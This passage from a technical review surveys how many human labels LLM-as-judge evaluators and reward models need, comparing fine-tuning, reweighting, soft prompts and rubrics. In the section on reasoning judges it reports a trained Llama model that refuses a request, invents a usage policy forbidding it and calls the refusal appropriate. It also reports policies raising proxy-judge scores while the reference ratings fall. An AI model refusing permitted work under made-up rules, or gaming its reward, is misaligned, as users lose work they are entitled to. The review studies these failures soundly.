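The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues expected this from a theoretical argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of m answers typically exceeds the average by about s√(2 log m). The strongest of 30 useless metrics is only a little stronger than the strongest of ten for the same reason. The argument assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of another. But a reward model is useful only because it can score answers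 nobody has compared, which would be impossible under that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for their explanation of it.

The shape of the curve is hard to determine. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sizes, and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fit that proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Both curves rise without limit, and they differ little over this range. Every doubling adds the same amount under log M, while under √(log M) the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as the one from 600 to 1,200.

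These results also give a reason to doubt the 2,000 threshold for newer models. About three of the ten sizes were at or below 2,000. If the gold score had stayed flat at those sizes and then risen in line with √(log M), the formula would have explained about 96% of the variation, but Aouad and colleagues measured 99.2%.

However, the number of prompts also increases along this curve. Every prompt in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the set of 600 covered two prompts and the set of 300,000 covered a thousand. The improvement could come mostly from seeing more kinds of request. If so, a team that collected one comparison for each of 600 different travel requests might do much better than the curve suggests for 600 comparisons, and a team that collected thousands of comparisons for the same few requests might gain very little.

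### Can agreement predict usefulness in training?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a team could keep adding labels until the held-out loss stopped falling, then use that loss as a guide to how the reward model would behave in use.

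Liu, Yu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they compared different kinds of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They fine-tuned language models to score answers from 0 to 9, again using labels from a model, gpt-oss-120b, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to write out their reasoning first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning judges generally agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the others did. After fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller on 738 held-out examples.

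The two kinds of judge still had very different effects when Liu and colleagues used them to train other language models. Models trained with a judge that scored immediately, even one with 14 billion parameters, earned rising scores from that judge while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of their answers fell. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose to a high level. A developer could have learned little about which judge to use from agreement on a fixed test set.

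Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that evaluators with similar agreement can differ greatly in the mistakes an optimiser will find. It doesn't show what happens after a learning curve flattens, because they didn't vary the number of labels. The amount of optimisation also matters. AutoMetrics, with a tau of only 0.247, seemed to help when GEPA used it to revise an agent's prompts, but Liu and colleagues trained their language models for up to 1,200 steps, with thousands of scored answers in each.

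Even training with the successful judges didn't produce good answers. One of the trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark, preferred Llama's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. gpt-oss-120b also rated such answers highly, so a judge that agreed with it perfectly would have rewarded them too, and more labels from gpt-oss-120b would not have corrected the mistake.

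## With the same labels, is it better to train a model or to prompt one?

Auto-Rubric's 70 pairs and the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model come from different experiments with different models, so they can't show which method makes better use of the same labels. Ryan and colleagues gave AutoMetrics and a fine-tuned ModernBERT the same labels, but they trained ModernBERT too briefly for its poor score to be strong evidence. *JudgeProfile*, a September 2026 paper from Meta and three universities, has a better comparison.

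### Reweighting against fine-tuning

The JudgeProfile researchers steer a fixed judge by reweighting. For each pair of answers, the judge says which has more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A logistic regression then learns from the labels how much each attribute counts:

P(the label is A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d₁ records which answer has more of the first attribute, w₁ is the weight of that attribute, and b corrects for any general lean towards answer A. For the travel team, the judge might find plan A more detailed and plan B more realistic, and the labels would show which matters more to users.

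The researchers compared reweighting with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. They used 17 collections of answer pairs, with 35,156 pairs for training and 11,765 for testing. They ran reweighting on 32, 64, 128 and 256 labels per collection (544, 1,088, 2,176 and 4,352 in total) and on the full training set, but ran LoRA only on 256 per collection and on the full set. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each method judged correctly.

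| Labels per collection | Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged judge | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| 32 | Reweighting | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| 64 | Reweighting | 66.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| 128 | Reweighting | 66.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| 256 | Reweighting | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| 256 | Fine-tuning | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
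| All (about 2,070) | Reweighting | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| All (about 2,070) | Fine-tuning | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

With 256 labels per collection, reweighting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges. For three of them, reweighting with 32 labels did better than fine-tuning with 256, but fine-tuning was easy to beat. Fine-tuning on 256 labels made Llama-4-Scout worse than it was with no labels, and it changed the two larger Qwen models by less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. Reweighting needed 128 labels per collection before it improved Qwen3.5-27B.

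With the full training set, fine-tuning beat prompting by 1.4 to 3.5 points for the three Qwen models. Llama-4-Scout was the exception. Each fine-tuning result comes from a single run, so the cause could be a training recipe that didn't suit that model.

### Where training overtakes reweighting

For the Qwen models, fine-tuning overtakes reweighting somewhere between 4,352 and 35,156 total labels. If the gap between the two methods changes linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, the crossover is at roughly 10,000 labels for the 4B model, 13,000 for the 27B and 19,000 for the 9B. These estimates assume a straight line through two points, so a different curve would give different numbers.

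The crossover is only about 560 to 1,090 labels for each of the 17 collections, and the travel team has just one collection. If labels from one collection don't help a fine-tuned model with another, the team could expect training to beat prompting at around a thousand labels of its own. If they do help, the team would need more than that, because it has no labels from other collections.

In a separate test with nine judges and three collections, the JudgeProfile researchers found that gains from reweighting flattened after 128 to 256 labels. They counted a curve as flat once every later doubling added less than one percentage point, which is a loose standard. Bai and colleagues' reward models gained about a point per doubling, so their whole curve would be borderline flat by this rule. In the table, reweighting still gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points from 256 labels per collection to the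 full set.

Only nine of the collections, with about two thirds of the test pairs, have human labels. Two have labels from AI systems, and six have benchmark answers. One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, is much too easy to learn, because the researchers selected only pairs in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborately formatted. Reweighting raised average accuracy on these pairs from 65% to 94%, probably by learning to pick the plainer answer. RM-Bench supplies only 2.4% of the test pairs, so it can't account for most of the gains in the table.

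Reweighting also takes many more model calls. The judge compares each pair on 87 attributes in both orders, which takes 174 calls, while a fine-tuned judge can answer in one. Using only the six most important attributes reduces this to 12 calls and lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points, but the researchers used the full training set to find those six.

### A hundred rated items

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that used ratings and categories instead of choices between two answers. The goal was for a judge to predict the spread of people's ratings of an item, not just the average. The paper compares LoRA fine-tuning with two methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged. One calibrates the judge's output probabilities. The other, which the paper introduces, adds a learned correction to the numbers passing through one layer of the model.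 In this table, lower numbers mean the predictions were closer to people's actual ratings.

| Task | Items used for training | Unchanged judge | Calibration | Correction inside the model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (chat answers) | 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval (coherence of summaries) | 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent (sentiment of sentences) | 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
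| DynaSent (sentiment of sentences) | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

A method that leaves the weights fixed performed best on all three tasks with 100 items, and fine-tuning performed best on the one task with 1,000. Lyu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The crossover between 100 and 1,000 items corresponds to a larger number of labels, because several people rated each item and the researchers used further labels to choose settings.

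Fine-tuning did much better here with 100 items than it did in JudgeProfile with 256 labels per collection, probably because the unchanged judges used the rating scale badly, which any of the three methods can learn to correct from a few examples. A choice between two answers has no scale to correct, so a fine-tuned judge has to learn something harder from its first few hundred labels.

With the full training sets, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B gave better predictions than the correction inside the model on 13 of 14 tasks. On the 11 tasks with ordered ratings, the average rank correlation with people's mean rating was 0.449 for the unchanged judge, 0.579 with the correction and 0.630 with fine-tuning.

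### Turning labels into a prompt

Reweighting and calibration need either access to more than the judge's final answer or many extra calls. A team that only wants to edit a prompt can still use labels to decide what goes into it. *JudgeProfile* tests this with the full training set by turning the six attributes with the largest weights into a written rubric and adding it to the judge's prompt.

| Judge | Unchanged | Rubric of six attributes | Reweighting the same six | Fine-tuning |
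|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 68.5% |

With 35,156 labels, training beat prompting for every judge, though only by 0.4 points for Llama-4-Scout. The rubric was a crude way to use so many labels, since it lists six attributes without explaining how to weigh them against each other. Among the Qwen models, the gap between the rubric and fine-tuning shrank from 6.1 points for the smallest to 2.3 for the largest. If that pattern continues, a team with a stronger judge would need more labels before training was worthwhile. Neither study shows whether a rubric learned from 70 pairs would beat fine-tuning on the same 70, because JudgeProfile includes no rubrics learned from small sets of labels, and Xie and colleagues didn't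 fine-tune a judge on their 70 pairs.

A prompt can also overfit the labels used to revise it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 texts for faithfulness and repeatedly revised the prompt for a DeepSeek judge to match those labels. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on the 540 texts but only 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. The held-out texts weren't simply harder, because another model, Kimi, scored 0.712 on the 540 texts and 0.711 on the held-out ones. The revisions had apparently fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes on the 540 texts.

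Research on tasks other than evaluation shows a similar crossover between prompting with examples and fine-tuning. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. Adding too many examples to the prompt lowered performance, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. But language models have so far gained little from examples when used as evaluators, so three rated travel plans in a prompt probably wouldn't match fine-tuning on 5,000.

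### Soft prompts

Soft prompt tuning is a compromise between prompting and training. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, before processing it. A written prompt can only supply vectors that belong to actual pieces of text. Soft prompt tuning puts extra vectors in front of them and lets training choose any values:

input = (p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n)

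The e vectors come from the rubric and the item to be judged, and the p vectors are the soft prompt. Training adjusts the p vectors to make the model more likely to give the same rating as people did, and leaves all the model's weights unchanged.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 32 extra vectors, which for Llama 3.1 8B means learning about 131,000 numbers. That is far fewer than the model's 8 billion weights but far more than the five numbers in the simplest version of Bridge, so there is no reason to expect soft prompts to level off with as few labels as calibration does. The method also requires feeding vectors directly into the model, which rules out most models available only through an online service.

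Janusko and colleagues tested it on FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and online-shop chatbots. Three people rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The training set had 9,615 replies and the test set 1,941, so each soft prompt learned from the averages of nearly 29,000 individual ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

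They trained soft prompts for four models on each of the three qualities. In all 12 combinations, a soft prompt added to a short standard rubric beat the rubric alone. Some gains were very large, with alpha for Qwen 3.5 0.8B rising from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity.

However, the starting points were abnormally low. People gave most replies a 4 or 5 for toxicity, where 5 means polite, but the Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale, and flipping its ratings raised its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. This mistake is easy to make when the instructions ask for a "toxicity" rating and the highest number means no toxicity. Even 32 random, untrained vectors sometimes improved on the standard rubric, presumably because they disturbed the model enough to stop it repeating the same few ratings.

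### What a longer guideline achieved

Janusko and colleagues also gave the untrained models the longer guideline that the human raters had used. This raised alpha on toxicity for all four models, without any labels for fitting. Alpha rose from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. The soft prompts for Llama averaged 0.752 over three training runs, so the guideline alone achieved about nine tenths of their improvement. This may be partly because the guideline states outright that 1 is worst and 5 is best.

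On bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and hurt others. The soft prompts beat it in every combination, but Janusko and colleagues reported whichever of two versions of each soft prompt did better on the test set, which slightly favours the soft prompts. They didn't train soft prompts on top of the guideline. A team in this position should write the guideline first, check that the judge reads the scale correctly, and then find out whether labels add anything.

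Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts also agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. But the GPT models had only the short rubric, and the longer guideline might have helped them as well.

To see whether the toxicity prompts worked beyond the dataset they were trained on, Janusko and colleagues tested them on 940 examples from ToxiGen, a collection of single statements that don't involve a customer or a shop. The soft prompts improved all four models, with the highest alpha, 0.619, for Qwen 3.5 9B. Without them, three of the four models had alphas below zero. Some of this improvement may again come from learning which end of the scale is which. Testing the longer guideline on ToxiGen would have shown how much, but they didn't do that.

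Janusko and colleagues trained every soft prompt on all 9,615 replies, so their experiment doesn't show how agreement changes with the number of replies. Agreement might have levelled off at 500 replies or still have been rising at 9,615. They also note that they did not compare soft prompts with LoRA, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning would have made better use of the same ratings.

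### Learning curves for fine-tuned judges

The clearest learning curve for a fine-tuned judge uses labels from GPT-4. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained models of three sizes to compare pairs of answers and measured how often their verdicts matched GPT-4's.

| Training examples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
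| 30,000 | 81.4% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% |

All three curves were still rising at 100,000 examples, but more slowly. The smallest model's gain per doubling fell from about 2.0 points at first to 1.3 at the end, and the largest model's gain fell from 1.4 to 0.7. Model size mattered more than the number of labels over this range, since the largest model with 3,500 examples beat the smallest with 100,000.

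These curves may not carry over to human labels, which are probably less consistent and therefore harder to learn. But Zhu and colleagues paid only about $4,000 for GPT-4 to label 100,000 examples, or 4 cents each. Three of the four fine-tuned judges that *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) examined had also learned from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Zhu and colleagues tested their trained judges on human labels from another dataset, PandaLM. The largest agreed with people 75.2% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%, so a judge can agree with people more often than the model it learned from. But they didn't publish a learning curve for agreement with people, or results for a prompted judge that used the same labels. Vicuna-13B, the obvious model to prompt, failed on 77% of the questions before fine-tuning, mostly because it didn't produce a pair of scores. Some of the first few thousand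 examples therefore taught the models the answer format, which newer models can usually follow from instructions.

### Exams and translations

Education researchers asked how many human scores an automatic scorer needs well before large language models existed. In *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, Heilman and Madnani (2015) studied 44 exam questions with answers of roughly 10 to 110 words. For each question, they trained a separate model to predict the score from the answer's length, words and word pairs. They drew 20 random training sets of each size, more than most recent studies of LLM judges do.

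| Scored answers per question | Average weighted kappa | Lowest question | Highest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.343 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.649 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| 400 | 0.688 | 0.473 | 0.828 |
| 800 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.851 |
| 1,600 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.863 |

Each doubling added 0.02 to 0.05. The last doubling added the least, which looks like the start of a plateau. But some questions had as few as 359 answers for training, so the rows don't all average over the same questions.

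Kappa varied more between questions than with the number of labels. With 100 scored answers, the easiest question had a higher kappa than the average question with 1,600. Heilman and Madnani tried to predict the kappa for new questions from the number of scored answers, the length of the answers and similar facts. Their predictions were off by 0.03 to 0.14 on average, depending on the dataset. An error of 0.14 is about as large as the gain from increasing the number of scored answers from 100 to 1,600, so the number of labels needed for one exam was a poor guide to the number needed for another.

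Their scorer learned about language only from the scored answers. If no answer in the training set contained "evaporates", it had no basis for treating the word as much the same as "turns to vapour". Later scorers started from models already trained on large amounts of text. *Investigating neural architectures for short answer scoring* reports that neural networks could beat a strong older method. They had already succeeded at scoring whole essays, where grammar and organisation count as well as content.

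Machine translation went through the same change. BLEURT, a metric published in 2020, is a language model trained first on millions of artificial sentence pairs and then on human ratings. The BLEURT paper reported that a few thousand ratings were enough for it to model human judgements. This does not mean that its agreement with people had stopped rising. COMET, from the same year, also combined a pretrained language model with human judgements of translations.

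Exam scoring has since moved towards combining training and prompting. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned language models on prompts that contained graded answers, so that the models would learn how to use such examples on a new topic. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini graded more accurately when its prompt contained more examples. A teacher could then supply just a handful of graded answers for a new exam question, because the model had already been trained on thousands of labels from earlier questions.

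## Does the number change on tasks the evaluator was not built or trained for?

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" in two senses. Ryan and colleagues call a task out-of-distribution if none of the available metrics was designed for it. The labels still come from the task itself, as when the travel team rates 80 plans and then scores new ones. More commonly, the term means that the outputs to be scored differ from the labelled ones, as they would if the team used its travel ratings to build an evaluator for restaurant recommendations. More travel ratings should help the team score travel plans, whichever metrics exist, but may not help it score restaurant recommendations.

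### When no existing metric fits the task

This table shows Kendall's tau on development data when AutoMetrics uses only the ready-made metrics in its bank, only generated ones, or both. The language model is Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Type | Ready-made only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval (sentence simplification) | In-distribution | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | In-distribution | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
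| EvalGen (product descriptions, 57 training labels) | Out-of-distribution | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| RealHumanEval (code edits) | Out-of-distribution | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| CoGym (travel plans, 37 training labels) | Out-of-distribution | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

If ready-made metrics struggled mainly because tasks were unfamiliar, they should do better than generated ones on the first two tasks and worse on the other three. Sentence simplification and code edits do not fit this pattern. In the example report for code edits, the two metrics with the largest weights are GRM and INFORM, which are general-purpose reward models. So a task can be out-of-distribution in Ryan and colleagues' sense even though existing metrics work on it about as well as anything else.

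The number of labels fits the results better. Generated metrics had their clearest advantage on the two smallest training sets, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that larger sets make it easier to filter out ready-made metrics that match the ratings by chance. But both small sets are also for unfamiliar tasks, so the table can't separate the two causes. The result for product descriptions also depends on how many metrics AutoMetrics retrieves. With 20 instead of 30, the full bank reached 0.522, higher than the generated metrics alone. Travel plans were the only task where generated metrics beat every version of the full bank that Ryan and colleagues tried.

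The learning curve for code edits is more useful because it varies the number of labels on one task. The generated metrics led at 10 and 20 labels, but the full bank led after about 80. We would expect this if the bank contains something useful but takes more labels to search.

By default, AutoMetrics leaves out the bank when there are fewer than 80 labels, whatever the type of task, because Ryan and colleagues expect most tasks to be out-of-distribution. This could be a poor choice for a team with 60 labelled chatbot answers. On HelpSteer2, leaving out the bank lowered tau from 0.387 to 0.308, although that result comes from a larger training set and the loss could be smaller with 60 labels.

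The data-size experiment doesn't show whether unfamiliar tasks generally need more labels. Its only out-of-distribution task was code edits, where AutoMetrics' tau was so low that the curve would look much the same whether it levelled off at 40 labels or 200.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) studied the other kind of out-of-distribution task in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four preference datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. HH-RLHF contains the crowdworkers' choices that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback contains preferences from GPT-4, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The reward models were built on language models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are now several generations old.

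On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose with the amount of data. SafeRLHF had the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% each time the data doubled. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, but at least half of SafeRLHF. However, 95% is a low bar, because a model can reach it early and keep improving steadily with each doubling of the data. For example, if a model's final accuracy is 70% and each doubling adds one point, it reaches 95% of that accuracy (66.5%) with about 9% of the data.

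The results were different on RewardBench, a general test of reward models with four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. With more training data, most scores stayed roughly flat and some fell. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every training size, training on UltraFeedback gave the best scores for ordinary chat, SafeRLHF for safety and HH-RLHF for reasoning.

Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF in one category, which they don't name. It is most likely safety, and it can't be reasoning, because HH-RLHF led there at every size. If it is safety, the smaller set had the advantage of being about the subject tested, while the larger set was mostly about other things. The result doesn't show that 10,000 SafeRLHF examples produce a better reward model in general.

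Some of the curves may also be flat more because of the models' limits than because of the data. In a separate experiment with deliberate label errors, Shen and colleagues found that most of their models were too weak at hard chat and reasoning to show clear differences. A model that can't follow a proof won't learn to judge proofs from more preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' later work supports this explanation, since more forum votes improved scores on objective questions mainly for larger models.

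### The same number of labels from different sources

Wang and colleagues also compared StackExchange with two other forums, using 800,000 pairs from each. Their 7-billion-parameter model agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.8% of the time after training on votes from StackExchange, 60.2% after Quora, and 55.1% after Reddit.

Doubling the in-distribution data raised the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' reward models by about one point. At that rate, the Reddit model would need about 200 times as many votes to close its 7.7-point gap with StackExchange. That estimate is probably too low, because more votes might not raise out-of-distribution agreement at all. Which votes worked better also depended on the benchmark. The Reddit model beat the Quora model on RewardBench, 77.0% to 69.0%, but scored below it on Chatbot Arena.

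For the travel team, a large public dataset could therefore be less useful than a much smaller one from people with similar tastes, and a general benchmark may not show which to choose.

### How more labels can lower agreement

Suppose the travel team collects ratings from backpackers, who like realistic, cheap plans, and then uses the evaluator for business travellers, who want realistic plans but don't care about the price. Let R be how realistic a plan is and C how cheap it is, with both on the same scale and uncorrelated. Backpackers rate plans as R + 0.75C, and business travellers rate them as R.

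The language model already favours realistic plans, so the evaluator's score is R + wC, where w starts at zero and approaches 0.75 as the team adds ratings from backpackers. Then

correlation with backpackers = (1 + 0.75w) / (1.25 × √(1 + w²))

correlation with business travellers = 1 / √(1 + w²)

As w grows from 0 to 0.75, the correlation with backpackers rises from 0.80 to 1.00, and the correlation with business travellers falls from 1.00 to 0.80. If the team holds out ratings only from backpackers, it will see steady improvement.

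If an evaluator also had to learn about realism from the ratings, its agreement with both groups would rise at first. Its agreement with business travellers could then peak and decline while its agreement with backpackers was still rising. The number of labels at which that peak occurs depends on how quickly the evaluator learns each preference, so a plateau measured on backpackers does not predict it.

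Even when the two groups agree, the evaluator can do badly because its labels may not cover the new task. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained a simple scoring layer on top of a language model with fixed weights, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested the results on UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF or SafeRLHF gave lower accuracy than training on SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences. The paper attributes this partly to low "connectivity", meaning that the training pairs were too weakly connected to the comparisons in the test. Adding more pairs like the ones already used wouldn't fix that, so agreement on the test would stay flat.

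### When training changes the model itself

Fine-tuning the whole model also risks altering what it already knows about good answers. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, looked for this problem in reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. They trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset, used it to relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels. They tested both models on the original dataset and on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness.

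An improvement on the original dataset wasn't always as large elsewhere. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, one large model beat its small teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

Le and colleagues suspected that training was pulling the model's internal representations towards features peculiar to the original dataset. They therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the untrained model:

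loss = preference loss + λ × squared change in the internal representations

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. When the large model was trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised its lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method had the largest gain over the teacher, or tied for it, in 41 of the 60 comparisons.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The penalty could also help by stopping the large model from copying its teacher's mistakes, which would be less of a problem with human labels. The penalty didn't always work. After training on HelpSteer3, one model with the penalty still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

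GRM's training also restricted changes to the model's internal representations. That may be one reason GRM was useful to AutoMetrics on code edits, though Ryan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Fine-tuned judges and unfamiliar formats

A fine-tuned judge can fail on familiar outputs if it is asked a different question about them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* tested four such judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the two sets of answer pairs and its correlation with the reference grades on Prometheus's set of single answers.

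| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at the kind of grading it was trained to do but did very poorly at comparing pairs of answers. Some of that failure came from the format. When the researchers had Prometheus grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 54.2% on JudgeLM's pairs and from 29.0% to 45.3% on PandaLM's.

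Accuracy fell less consistently when the dataset changed but the format did not. On PandaLM's human-labelled test pairs, JudgeLM was nearly as accurate as PandaLM, and Auto-J was more accurate. PandaLM did much worse than JudgeLM on JudgeLM's pairs, but JudgeLM had an advantage there because GPT-4 had labelled both those pairs and JudgeLM's training data.

The judges had also learned to favor answers that looked polished. On sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looked more polished, the four judges were right 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was right 64.2% to 76.6% of the time.

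The researchers argue that fine-tuning turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of JudgeLM's size, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, just below JudgeLM's 82.4%. JudgeLM's broader knowledge of language added very little on the familiar task, and fine-tuning seems to have made that knowledge harder to use on other tasks.

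JudgeLM also did worse when its prompt changed. Adding a few examples lowered its accuracy on its own test to 68.6%. Instructing Auto-J and Prometheus to look for a specific problem, such as factual errors, made little difference. A team can't adapt a judge like these to restaurant recommendations by rewriting the rubric, so the team would probably need new labels and more training.

A judge with unchanged weights is easier to adapt. For example, Auto-Rubric's criteria improved accuracy on benchmarks other than the dataset they came from. Janusko and colleagues' soft prompts improved agreement on ToxiGen, though some of that gain may have come from correcting a reversed rating scale.

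The four fine-tuned judges were built on language models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may keep more of their general ability after fine-tuning. The study also tested each judge only after full training. A judge trained on fewer labels might have done worse on its own test but followed new instructions better.

### When the AI system changes

The travel team's labels can become out of date when it switches to a better model for writing the plans, even if the users and rating scale stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this change in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to a question with a known solution, so the labels recorded correctness rather than human preference.

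On competition maths, every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers. At least part of this loss came from the old training data, because judges trained on the stronger answers did better on them. If the stronger answers were simply harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes were subtler, these newer judges should also have done worse on them than on the weak answers, but they did better.

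Judges trained on newer answers usually did almost as well as the older judges on older, weaker answers, and sometimes did better. A judge trained first on weak answers and then on strong ones performed more evenly across the two kinds than a judge trained on only one.

The judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. If the travel team trains its evaluator on some plans for a weekend in Rome and tests it on other plans for the same request, the team may overestimate agreement on requests the evaluator has never seen. The team should hold out whole requests instead, and include plans from the new model as soon as it switches.

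## How do the quality and choice of labels change the number?

Even labels for the right requests and the right AI system contain mistakes, and people sometimes disagree because they want different things. Both limit the agreement a team can measure between the evaluator and people. Mistakes also raise the number of labels the team needs to fit the evaluator, though choosing carefully what to label may lower that number.

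### The ceiling

Suppose one plan in every pair is the one users truly prefer, and each rater picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they make mistakes independently, their agreement rate A is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Shen and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 73% for answers to general instructions and 76% for summaries. If A = 0.73, then q, the chance that a single human label matches the truly preferred answer, is 0.84. A perfect evaluator always picks that answer, so it would agree with 84% of single labels. For summaries, it would agree with 86%. An evaluator can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because a perfect evaluator makes no mistakes, while either of two human raters can.

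The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, people always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Their overall agreement is still 73%, but even a perfect evaluator would score only 73%, because it would match the random choices half the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%. In *EUDAIMONIA*, annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of comparisons, so the ceiling could be from 89% to 94% if each comparison had two options and the test used single labels. The judge scored 86.7%, so it may have had more room to improve than the 88.9% figure suggests.

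The two raters also have to come from the same pool and make unrelated mistakes. If a polished layout misleads both of them, they agree more often than their accuracy would justify, and an evaluator that makes the same mistake also scores higher.

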